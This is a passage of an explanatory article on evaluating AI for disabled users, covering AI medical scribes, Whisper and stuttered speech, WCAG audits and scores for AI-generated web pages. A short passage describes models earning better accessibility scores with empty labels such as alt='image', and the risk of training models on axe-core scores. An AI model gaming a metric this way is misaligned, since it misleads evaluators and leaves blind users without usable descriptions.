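Hallucination matters most where somebody acts on the transcript. In 2024 Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that doctors had used Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, for more than seven million visits. Such tools, called AI scribes, record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical note. They can invent details when transcribing or when drafting the note. Some 40% of general practitioners in the United Kingdom say they have used an AI scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

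Ontario tested such products before approving them for its doctors. Its procurement agency gave each vendor the same two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to check the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved products produced notes containing made-up information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned any. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

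All 20 vendors passed because accuracy made up only 4% of the score and had no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified. The province asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. It therefore approved the products without evidence of how well they work for patients with aphasia, a stutter or an unfamiliar accent.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). A doctor should notice a drug she did not prescribe, but she is less able to catch an invented symptom if the patient has aphasia, because she may not have been sure what he meant. He may also struggle to correct the note, even if he sees it. The auditor general also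 found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked the notes.

Estimates of how often scribes make errors vary widely. Medical Economics (2026) reported on a trial in which 31 physicians used a scribe to write 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They reviewed 356 of the notes and found hallucinations in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% to be free of significant errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, in *One note in three*. They used AI models to search for errors and told two other models to reject every supposed error they reasonably could. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination, which could not have taken place.

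Fox and colleagues then varied the standard for what counts as a failure, and the share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97%. The same product can therefore look fairly safe or almost useless depending on the standard. A hospital learns very little from comparing two vendors' published figures unless both used the same one.

### Whisper and five kinds of stutter

Hallucination is also a problem for people who stutter, about 1% of the world's population. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, Interspeech 2025) tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts. Both researchers stutter. The clips came from a public collection in which the stutters were already labelled, but Sridhar corrected the labels of 653 clips because fluent listeners had often confused a stutter with an ordinary hesitation. A drawn-out "um" may only mean that the speaker is thinking, but a strained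 voice or a change in breathing can show that they are stuck.

Sridhar and Wu compared blocks (in which the speaker briefly cannot make a sound), prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words and interjections such as "um". They transcribed every clip twice, once word for word and once without the disfluencies.

| | Whisper large-v2 (2022) | Whisper large-v3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| WER, fluent clips | 23.4% | 23.0% |
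| WER, stuttered clips, disfluencies removed from the reference | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| WER, stuttered clips, word-for-word reference | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| Hallucinations, fluent clips | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Hallucinations, stuttered clips | 14% | 2.9% |
| Hallucinations, clips with repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The error rates are high even for fluent speech, probably because three seconds of speech give the software little context, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing the groups. Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-j-just", caused the most trouble. They are also more specific to stuttering than repeated words or "um", which everyone says sometimes, so a test set of ordinary hesitant speech would contain few repeated sounds.

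The newer version hallucinated much less, though the figures may overstate the improvement. To choose clips to check by hand, the researchers ran each one through Whisper twice and looked for large differences between the runs or more than four added words. The older version tended to add whole sentences, such as an invitation to subscribe to a YouTube channel. The newer one often adds only a word or two to complete a sentence, and the filter could miss additions that short. Some of the remaining hallucinations are insulting. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", the newer version wrote "oink" six times.

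### Word for word, or what the speaker meant

The newer Whisper also removed more of the stuttering from its transcripts. The older version transcribed one speaker as saying "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", while the newer one wrote "so just". Sridhar and Wu regard this as a loss, though most companies would see it as progress. In their view, a word-for-word transcript gives people who stutter control over how others see their speech, and lets them and their therapists study it.

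Other people who stutter want the opposite, at least for everyday use. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The adults who stutter preferred transcripts of what they intended to say when they used speech recognition to communicate, while the pathologists preferred exact transcripts for assessment and record-keeping. The same researchers reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that about 59% of those on speech recognition aimed for the intended words, often without acknowledging the choice. Fewer than 20% of all the papers reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with pathologists.

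The choice affects which software looks best. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 freely available models on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter and scored each model against both kinds of reference. These are the leading model on each measure and Whisper:

| | WER, intended words | Rank | WER, word for word | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
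| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

The difference comes largely from how the models produce text. Canary and Whisper predict each piece of text partly from what they have already written, so they tend to turn broken speech into a normal sentence. NVIDIA's model trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) relies much more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps more of the repetitions. NVIDIA trained its models on largely the same recordings, so the training data alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

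Models that smooth out a stutter have to infer the intended words, and the resulting errors can be hard to recognise. One man in the interviews was trying to say "I had therapy" and repeated the beginning of the last word several times. Canary's transcript was "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The CTC model's transcript ended in "they they a rapi", which is no more accurate, but a reader can see that something went wrong.

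Automatic scores that measure meaning can still miss serious errors and penalize harmless differences from the reference. Researchers have also tried two of these scores, BERTScore and SeMaScore, on dysarthric speech. When another speaker said "you're you're you're a bully", Whisper produced "your your bullet". BERTScore gave this transcript 0.84 out of 1, while SeMaScore gave it a more sensible 0.37. But SeMaScore also marked "20 percent" down to 0.63 because the reference spelled out "twenty". WER also counted the numeral as an error, which made one word in three wrong.

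Mei and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together, including a separate hallucination rate. In their audit, nine other automatic measures also showed that the services performed worse for people with aphasia, so WER is probably enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether a gap exists. To judge whether a transcript is safe to act on, an evaluator has to decide whether the user needs the intended words, as in dictating an email, or the exact words, as in assessing a patient's speech, and then read at least some of the transcripts. The two uses require different reference transcripts, so a product that people use for both should have to publish both error rates.

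It could also show the user both versions. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes a system that repairs transcripts of stuttered speech and reports interviews with 16 people who stutter. A third of them wanted to compare the original with the repaired text. Seeing both would have given the man who said "therapy" a chance to catch the error "the tape". But two thirds wanted the software to correct their speech instantly during phone calls, presentations and job interviews, where the listener would receive a wrong guess before the speaker had time to check it.

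## Web accessibility audits: testing for barriers instead of averages

A web accessibility audit looks for barriers to disabled users, such as a button that nobody can press without a mouse. In a conformance audit, auditors compare a website with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of requirements first published in 1999 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. They decide whether the site meets each requirement, and it cannot make up for one barrier by doing well elsewhere. Most tests of speech recognition, by contrast, count errors and average them.

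W3C calls these requirements success criteria. *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) describes each as a "testable statement that will be either true or false" for a given page. One criterion requires enough contrast between text and its background, and another requires that everything on the page work from a keyboard. The criteria have three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA, and most audits aim for AA. Version 2.1 of the guidelines has 50 criteria at levels A and AA.

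### One unlabelled field in a checkout

Suppose an online pharmacy's checkout has 25 fields. A blind customer uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud and identifies each field from a label in the page's code. The developer labelled 24 fields but forgot the one for the card's security code. The words "Security code" appear beside it on the screen, but nothing in the page's code connects them to the field, so she hears only that there is a text box. Unless she guesses what belongs there, she cannot pay for her medicine.

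An average would make this checkout look good, because 96% of its fields have labels. The score would be the same if the missing label had been on an optional discount box, but then the customer could have finished her order.

Under WCAG, the checkout with the unlabelled security code fails. A page has to meet five conformance requirements, each of which a checkout could break:

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
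|---|---|---|
| Conformance level | The page meets every criterion at the chosen level and the levels below it | One field has no label |
| Full pages | No part of the page is exempt | The owner asks the auditor to skip the payment form |
| Complete processes | Every page in a series of steps conforms | Three pages conform, but the payment page does not |
| Accessibility-supported technology | The page relies only on features that work with users' browsers and assistive software | Screen readers cannot read the kind of label the developer used |
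| Non-interference | Content that does not conform leaves the rest of the page usable | A keyboard user can move into a video player but not out again |

The rule on complete processes matters most to the pharmacy's customer. *How to build more accessible websites with WCAG 2.2*, from freeCodeCamp, explains that every page of a checkout has to conform at the level the owner claims. If she can't get through the fourth page, she can't complete her order, even if the first three are faultless.

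A percentage of criteria met would also mislead because a page automatically meets any criterion that applies to nothing on it. A page without video, for example, passes every criterion on captions. A simple page could get a high percentage this way and still have an unusable form.

But a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how serious each failure is. The missing labels on the security code and the discount box break the same criteria, although only the one on the security code prevents the purchase. Word error rate also ignores how serious each error is. W3C suggests that auditors record the severity of each failure, which at least helps the owner decide what to repair first.

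### How auditors choose which pages to test

Large websites have too many pages to check by hand, so auditors test a sample. WCAG-EM 2.0, non-binding guidance that W3C published on 23 July 2026, describes how to choose and test that sample. It replaced a 2014 version for websites and also covers apps, kiosks and other digital products. One of its editors, who works for the Dutch government, writes on hidde.blog that the government collects audit reports on thousands of its websites and apps, and that almost all of these audits used WCAG-EM. Auditors in other countries use it less.

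The auditor and the client first agree on what the audit covers, which WCAG level to aim for, and which browsers and assistive software the product has to work with. They can't leave out parts because they are awkward to include, so an audit of a bank's website, for example, covers the area behind the login and any third-party content on the site.

The auditor then explores the product and lists its essential functions, the different kinds of page, the technologies behind them, and the pages that everyone passes through, such as the home page and the login. The list also includes any pages that matter particularly to disabled people.

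The auditor uses this list to pick a structured sample that covers every item at least once. The sample should be varied because fifty product pages built from one template reveal little more than a single page does. The auditor then adds randomly chosen pages equal to 10% of the structured sample, so a structured sample of 80 pages gets 8 more. If any chosen page belongs to a process, the auditor also adds the rest of that process, along with any common and critical detours. For example, if the sample includes a payment page, the auditor adds the rest of the checkout, including detours such as entering a new delivery address.

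During testing, the auditor fills in the forms, makes mistakes on purpose and checks the error messages. If the random pages contain a new type of content or a new kind of failure, the structured sample was not varied enough, and the auditor chooses more pages. This continues until the random pages contain nothing new.

A random sample of eight pages is likely to catch common faults but not rare ones. If a quarter of the pages on a large site have a fault that the structured sample missed, the random sample will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only 5% of the pages have it, the chance is 34%. The sample will almost certainly miss a fault on a single rarely visited page, even if somebody badly needs that page. W3C therefore does not let owners use a sample to claim that a whole website conforms.

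The auditor may add an overall score to the final report, but W3C discourages relying on it, warning that aggregated scores "can be misleading". W3C knows of no single measure that is reliable, accurate and practical enough. This is one reason WCAG 2 has no rating scheme.

### What automated scans find and miss

Scores are still popular because software can produce them for huge numbers of pages. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. In 2026 its software detected an average of 56.1 errors per home page, up from 51 the year before. The web designer Matthias Ott (2026) reports in *This, Still Not for Everyone* that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable failure, compared with 94.8% in 2025 and 97.8% in 2019. Six types of error made up 96% of the total: low-contrast text, images without a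 text description, form fields without a label, empty links, empty buttons, and pages whose code does not identify their language.

Almost every home page would therefore fail an audit, so the verdict alone does little to distinguish a fairly usable site from an unusable one. The remaining 4.1% would not necessarily pass, because software can check only some of the criteria. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an image described as "red, white, and blue bird". A scan would accept the image because it has a description, but a person would notice that it is the American Airlines logo and that the description should identify the airline.

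Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, measured how much a scan misses. They saved copies of 24 pages from expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms and checked whether software could find the failures the experts had reported. They compared axe-core, a widely used checker that applies fixed rules, with AI agents that could operate the page in a browser. Each agent had instructions for one criterion and could press keys, take screenshots and record where the keyboard focus went.

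| Problem | Reported by experts | Found by axe-core | Found by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive software cannot identify a control or its state | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| The code does not reflect the page's visible structure | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| An image lacks an adequate description | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| A function does not work from the keyboard | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| The keyboard focus moves in a confusing order | 7 | 0 | 6 |
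| A keyboard user gets stuck | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All problems, including other types | 78 | 28 | 67 |

Axe-core would probably have caught the pharmacy's unlabelled field, but it found none of the 17 problems with keyboard use, so a site could get a clean scan and still be useless to someone who cannot use a mouse. The 36% of problems it found overall overstates its performance, because the experts had used axe-core for some of their findings. Without those findings, its share falls to 28%. HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of websites, cites a British government comparison in which every automated tool found fewer than half of the errors. Researchers now also use such scans to grade web pages written by AI.

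The agents found 86% of the failures that experts had found, but also reported 53 that the experts had not listed. Mishra and colleagues thought that 27 of these might be real problems, though nobody has checked them independently. An auditor who used the agents would have to examine every finding, knowing that perhaps half were false alarms.

### Whether conformance makes a site easier to use

Even a perfect audit can only show whether a site meets the criteria. To find out how well those criteria match the difficulties people actually have, Power, Freire and colleagues asked 32 blind people to use 16 websites (*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, 2012). Ten people tried each site, describing their actions aloud as they did everyday tasks such as booking concert tickets or looking up council tax. Whenever they ran into a problem, they stopped to rate it on a four-point scale from cosmetic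 to catastrophic.

They encountered 1,383 problems, and only 50.4% were covered by a clearly relevant criterion in WCAG 2.0, the version then in force. An auditor who applied every criterion perfectly would have had no reason to report the rest. In the largest group of uncovered problems, 187 in all, information was missing from the page where people expected it or appeared where they would not have looked.

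Pages that met a criterion sometimes still had the problem it was meant to prevent. In 117 cases, participants could not tell where a link would take them, and 41 of those cases were on pages that met the criterion for link descriptions. Some sites provided a text description of their videos, as the guidelines allow, but participants wanted a spoken one.

Accessibility specialists on WebAIM's mailing list replied promptly to the study. Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that the problems were real but doubted that an accessibility standard had to cover them. Léonie Watson (2012) pointed out that slow pages and broken links hinder everyone, and that W3C would struggle to write a testable rule about them. A rule on speed, for example, would have to define how slow is too slow, and on whose connection. She also asked whether guidelines that covered broken links would have to cover factual mistakes too.

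Power and colleagues had expected this objection. They answered that accessibility means being able to use the web, whatever gets in the way, and that WCAG already covers some general usability, such as helping people correct their errors. They also cited earlier research in which blind people rated the same problems as more severe than sighted people did. This is plausible, because a sighted visitor can see at a glance that they have landed on the wrong page, while a blind visitor may have to listen to much of it first.

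The objection could explain only part of the gap. WCAG 2.0 covered none of the 256 problems the study recorded in six categories, including misplaced content, slow pages and broken links. If all 256 are set aside as usability problems, WCAG still covered only 62% of the remaining 1,127. The objection is reasonable advice for people who write standards, because a standard needs rules that auditors can test. But someone who wants to know whether blind customers can buy a ticket has to count every problem that stops them, even if it also annoys sighted customers.

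Two studies of the first version of WCAG had similar results. In a 2004 investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, people with a range of disabilities tried 100 websites, and the guidelines covered 55% of the problems. Rømen and Svanæs found in 2008 that the guidelines covered 27%, although that study had seven users and two websites. W3C has added criteria since 2012, so the 50.4% figure may no longer hold, but WCAG 2.2 still doesn't require fast pages or working links.

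Power and colleagues also compared the sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 with those that did not, and found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems. Only four of the 16 sites conformed at any level, and the researchers also counted as conforming three sites that had failed the basic level through a single error each. These seven sites averaged 59 problems, and the other nine averaged 108. With so few sites, a statistical test can easily miss a real benefit, so the result is weak evidence against the guidelines. The sites also differed in size and purpose, so conformance may not have caused the gap.

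The number of different criteria a site violated correlated with the number of problems each user encountered (r = 0.54), but the total number of violations did not. This is a reason to be wary of WebAIM's average of 56.1 errors, which also combines barriers that affect different people. Low-contrast text can make a page unreadable for someone with poor eyesight but doesn't affect someone who listens to it through a screen reader, so two sites with 56 errors each could be very different for a blind visitor.

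W3C (2026) is trying to bring users' experience into the guidelines themselves. Its September draft of WCAG 3.0 includes "assertions", which are public statements by an organisation about what it has done, such as testing its captions with people who need them and dealing with the problems they found. Readers would still have to take the organisation's word for it, and the draft needs several more years of work.

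### Disagreements over findings and samples

Two auditors can reach different answers on the same true-or-false criterion. Power and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Giorgio Brajnik and others, in which 22 experts and 27 non-experts applied WCAG 2.0. For half of the criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were not real.

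Auditors also disagree because they choose different pages. One may treat a news article and a press release as the same kind of page and include only one in the sample, while another includes both. *Optimising the website accessibility conformance evaluation methodology* (2022) criticised WCAG-EM because its sampling is not based on probability and may be biased. If an auditor picks pages by judgement, nobody can calculate from the results how many of the site's other pages are likely to fail.

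Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMAL-EM*, propose using software to group the pages first. Their method counts the HTML tags on each page, which mark items such as headings, images and buttons, and groups pages with similar counts. It then calculates what share of each page consists of interactive or embedded elements, and how much this share varies within the group.

Hambley and colleagues tried their method on four websites, using 388 to 500 pages from each. On three of the sites, groups whose pages varied more had more barriers, with correlations of 0.37 for the University of Cambridge, 0.61 for the University of Manchester's student site and 0.76 for the book review site Goodreads. On the Manchester site, groups with higher average complexity had slightly fewer barriers, so complexity itself was not the problem. Pages built from a common template tended to have few barriers,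 while small groups of one-off pages had a disproportionate number. The researchers therefore advise auditors to focus on the groups with the most variation.

The advice fails when the template itself is faulty. On the fourth site, the Eclipse Foundation's, shared components repeated the same barriers on every page, so variation did not help locate them.

Hambley and colleagues also counted barriers with axe-core, the checker that missed every keyboard problem in the test by Mishra and colleagues. Their method may therefore send auditors to pages with many faults that software can detect, and away from pages with few such faults where a keyboard user gets stuck. The structure of a page also doesn't show how much depends on it, since an application for disability benefits may have nearly the same code as a newsletter form.

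### Applying the method to AI systems

Much of this procedure would work for AI. An evaluator can choose test cases for variety, add some at random, and choose more whenever the random ones reveal a new kind of failure. Following each task to its end would be especially useful. When a paralysed man asks a voice assistant to call his carer, the assistant has to wake up, recognise the command, find the right contact and place the call. Word error rate measures only the recognition step. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the call fails almost one time in five.

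An AI evaluation modeled on an accessibility audit would also prevent good results from offsetting bad ones. If Ontario had evaluated AI scribes this way before approving them, it would have set a minimum accuracy that each scribe had to meet, whatever its other strengths.

True-or-false criteria are harder to transfer to AI systems, because a system may get something right today and wrong tomorrow, while a missing label is missing every time the page loads. When Mishra and colleagues ran their agents a second time on the same saved pages with the same model, GPT-5.5, nine of the 250 verdicts changed. That is a small share, but one failed criterion is enough to fail a page, so any of the nine could have changed the result of an audit.

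A criterion such as "The note mentions no drug that the doctor did not prescribe" is either true or false of one medical note. But an AI scribe writes thousands of notes, and eventually one will be wrong, so an evaluator has to decide what failure rate is tolerable and run enough tests to detect a higher one. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the users at risk depend on the system.

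Web auditors have no accepted failure rate that AI evaluators could borrow. W3C conceded in its 2020 draft that no large, complex software had ever been free of bugs. Some owners say that their website "substantially conforms" to WCAG, but W3C has never defined how many failures that phrase allows. An acceptable rate would have to depend on the task. A shop could tolerate an assistant that mishears one discount code in twenty, but the same rate would be unacceptable when someone asks the assistant to call their carer at night.

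## Web pages written by AI: what an automated accessibility score counts

People can now build a website by describing it to an AI model, and many publish the result without reading the code, a practice known as vibe coding. They are unlikely to notice an unlabelled form field, because the page looks fine on the screen. An automated scan with axe-core can catch that fault on thousands of pages with little effort, so researchers use such scans to compare models.

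One of the resulting rankings is the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC), which the Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation and the software company ServiceNow launched in May 2025. For the January 2026 edition, 37 models each built one page in each of 28 categories, such as sports and government. The prompts did not mention accessibility. Axe-core then counted the WCAG violations on each page.

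AIMAC expresses the result as a "debt", so lower is better, and zero means that axe-core found no serious or critical fault. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro came first with 2.77 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview last with 10.65. Across its 28 pages, the Google model left 47 links without a name that a screen reader could announce, and 29 form controls without a label. AIMAC has since grown to at least 43 models, according to ServiceNow (2026), and all the leading companies have released newer models. The January ranking is out of date, but it still illustrates well how such a score works.

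### How AIMAC adds up the faults

A critical fault, such as an unlabelled form field, starts at 5 points. A serious one, such as text that is too pale against its background, starts at 2. Repeats of the same fault on the same page add less and less:

points for one type of fault = base weight × (1 + k × log₂ N)

N is the number of times the fault occurs on the page, and log₂ N is the number of doublings from one to N, so it is 0 for one occurrence, 1 for two and 3 for eight. The factor k is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.5 for most of the serious ones and 0.33 for low contrast. A page's score is the sum over all its types of fault, and a model's score is the median score of its 28 pages.

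AIMAC gives repeated violations less weight because one colour in a style sheet can make 50 pieces of text too pale, and a developer can repair them all with a single edit. Contrast would otherwise dominate the score, since it accounted for 82.8% of the violations in the benchmark, compared with 1.0% for missing form labels. The formula penalises a page 6.38 points for 100 pale texts, instead of 200 points. The score therefore comes close to counting the separate mistakes a developer would have to fix, although a visitor with poor eyesight still has to struggle through all 100 texts.

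### One missing label against 24 pale texts

Suppose two models each build a checkout for the online pharmacy. The first makes 24 pieces of text too pale and gets everything else right. The second leaves only the field for the card's security code without a label.

| | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 low-contrast texts | 2 × (1 + 0.33 × log₂ 24) | 5.03 |
| One unlabelled field | 5 × (1 + 0.75 × log₂ 1) | 5.00 |

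The second checkout scores slightly better, although it may prevent a blind customer from buying her medicine. The pale text in the first would not affect her.

For a customer who has low vision and reads the screen himself, the pale text is a worse fault than the missing label. He can see the words "Security code" beside the field, so the missing label doesn't affect him. But if the pale text includes the dose or the price, he may order the wrong thing. No fixed pair of weights can suit both customers. An evaluator could avoid choosing weights by reporting contrast faults and screen-reader faults as separate scores, which takes no extra testing because axe-core already records the type of every fault.

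People who control a computer by voice activate a button by speaking the words they see on it. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, describe an AI-built site with a button that read "EpochHistory, in context" on the screen but was named "Go to course catalog" in the code. The hidden name helps people who use a screen reader, but a voice user who speaks the visible words may get no response.

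Huq and colleagues tested newer models than AIMAC's January edition did, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They had coding agents build 90 websites, divided equally between course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. Software then worked through each site as a visitor would, while axe-core and two other checkers scanned it at several points. Every site had violations, in about 80 elements on average, and every site had text with too little contrast. Three blind people tried one site of each kind:

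| Website | Elements flagged by the scans | Problems reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 |

The travel journal had the most flagged elements but caused the testers the fewest problems. Someone using that count to choose among the three sites for a blind user would have rejected it first. Low contrast probably explains some of this mismatch, since it was by far the most common violation in the study and doesn't affect someone who is listening to the page. The tasks also differed, and a tester has more chances to get stuck filling in a recipe form than reading an itinerary. Three testers and three sites are too few to establish how well scans predict people's difficulties in general.

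### What the median leaves out

AIMAC uses the median so that one unusual page does not distort a model's score. With 28 categories, the 13 worst pages could get worse without limit and the median would stay the same. AIMAC's *Government* page lists every model's result for one category, and some of them differ greatly from the overall score:

| Model | Overall rank | Overall score | Government page | Critical faults | Serious faults |
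|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 1 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 2 | 3.05 | 7.66 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3 | 3.05 | 4.94 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 | 7.54 | 25.56 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37 | 10.65 | 4.28 | 0 | 11 |

The last two columns refer to the government page. Qwen3 235B would have kept its overall score of 7.54 even if its government page had scored 100. That page could matter more than the other 27 to a disabled person, who can use another shop but can't apply to another government for benefits. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last overall, but its government page was better than those of the second- and third-ranked models.

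Each figure in the government column comes from a single page, so a city choosing a model should not rely on that column either. When Huq and colleagues had agents build the same site three times with identical settings, the best and worst versions differed by an average of 6.6 points on their 100-point accessibility scale. The city would do better to generate several pages of the kind it needs and look at the worst one.

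Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* scores models in a way that is closer to a conformance audit, because a page passes only if it meets every check. Eight models built 1,280 pages without accessibility instructions, and 12% of the pages passed. The best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, had a pass rate of 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged more detected failures per page than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (4.5 against 3.1), but more of its pages passed (14% against 8%), so the two measures rank these models in opposite order.

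Microsoft also wrote its own checks for each task, such as whether the space bar ticks a checkbox. GPT-5.4 Mini's pages averaged 0.26 failures that axe-core detected and 1.20 that only Microsoft's checks detected. A ranking based on axe-core alone would have left out about four fifths of that model's known failures. AIMAC's makers acknowledge that their scans cannot find problems with keyboard navigation, and they describe a low score as a cleaner starting point.

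### Descriptions that pass a scan and carry no information

An automated scan would accept an airline logo described only as a bird. It also accepts an image that a model has labelled alt="image" in the page's code, although a blind visitor then hears only the word "image". This label is hardly better for the visitor than a missing description, but it improves the model's score.

Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, looked for such empty text in 300 interfaces built by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They gave the same three models definitions of six types of fault and had them judge the code. The models reported 541 faults that automated checks would miss, nearly two per interface. Buttons with vague labels such as "Submit" made up 27% of them, and links such as "Read more" another 26%. The total is uncertain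 because the paper's counts by type add up to 1,086.

Calò and colleagues measured how much the judges missed by planting one fault in each of 721 copies of the interfaces. Recall, the share of planted faults caught, was 92% for Gemini, 84% for Claude and 80% for GPT-4o. The judges nearly always flagged a useless image description, but GPT-4o caught only half of the headings that did not match the text below them. High recall does not rule out false alarms, so some of the 541 violations may not be real. Faults in real pages may also be subtler than planted ones such as a form field labelled "Field 1".

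Four researchers trained in accessibility then judged 324 elements from nine of the interfaces, and they often disagreed. Calò and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two reviewers each flag 20 out of 100 elements at random, they will agree on 68 on average, mostly on elements that neither flags. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Only 8 of the 20 elements that each reviewer flagged were also flagged by the other, even though the two agree on 76% of elements overall.

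The four researchers' average kappa was about 0.24, close to this example. The AI judges agreed with the researchers about as much as the researchers agreed with each other. Calò and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the judges are about as reliable as people, but the people were not very reliable.

The disagreements centred on borderline cases, such as whether "Submit" is a sufficient label when the page has only one form. Somebody who listens to the page from the top will know what the button submits, but somebody who asks the screen reader for a list of all the buttons will hear "Submit" without its context. Both are ordinary ways to use a screen reader, so the answer depends on the user, and more training for the reviewers would not settle it. Calò and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with people who use assistive technology.

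They also see a risk for developers who train models to get high axe-core scores. Rewarding a model for including a description, whatever it contains, does little to teach the model to write a good one.

### AI-written pages compared with human-written ones

These results do not show that people write more accessible pages than AI does. AIMAC's AI-generated government pages averaged 9.4 violations, while existing government websites averaged 37.2 errors in WebAIM's annual scan. AIMAC notes that the two figures come from different tools, which count different things. The pages also differ, because a real government site has collected years of notices and documents, while a generated one starts from a short prompt. The gap is wide enough to be encouraging, but these figures don't show how much of it is due to the model.

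Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Human or LLM?*. They took ten existing websites and had a model summarise the code block by block. A separate copy of the model then rewrote the code from the summaries, without seeing the original or any mention of accessibility. The researchers ran two automated checkers on both versions and calculated what share of the elements that could have had a violation did have one.

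| Checker | Human-written | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's AChecker | 42.5% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| QualWeb | 12.5% | 10.5% | 11.3% |

Both models did better than people on average, but two of the ten websites account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's advantage on AChecker. Without those two, the rates would be 38.0% for people and 36.3% for GPT-4o. The human code was better on four of the ten sites.

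The models also did better on some types of fault than on others. GPT-4o roughly halved the contrast violations, which made up 80% of all violations AChecker found. It did worse than people at using ARIA, a set of code attributes that identify a custom-built control to a screen reader and indicate its state, such as open or closed. Because the measure counts every violation equally, a large improvement in contrast could outweigh new obstacles for blind users. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores severity and does not fully reflect people's experience.

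Telling GPT-4o to comply with WCAG did not help in that experiment; its violation rate on AChecker rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. Newer models respond much better to such instructions. Fairchild reports in *AI-generated accessibility, an update* that the sentence "All output MUST be accessible" raised the share of pages that passed Microsoft's test from 12% to 37%. Detailed guidance, with a second round in which the agent reviewed its own page, raised it to 86%. Because the guidance recommends testing before submission with axe-core, which Microsoft also uses in its grading, users might notice a smaller improvement than the pass rate suggests.

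Accessibility guidance can also break other features of a site. Huq and colleagues gave their agents a popular set of accessibility instructions and rebuilt 24 of the sites. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the share of functional tests passed fell from 97% to 78%. For the meal planners, that share fell from 93% to 63%. A narrower set of instructions, which came with scripts for checking contrast, improved the accessibility score just as much and lowered the share of tests passed by only three points. Someone comparing only accessibility scores would have rated the two sets of instructions about equally, though the first left many more features that did not work for anybody.

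## Image descriptions for blind users: errors the user cannot check

A blind person who photographs a tin and asks an app what is in it may have to open the tin to check the answer, whereas a sighted web developer who doubts an image description can look at the image. Apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI send the photo to a multimodal model, which describes it and answers questions about it. Blind people can also get help from sighted volunteers by video, through services such as Be My Eyes.

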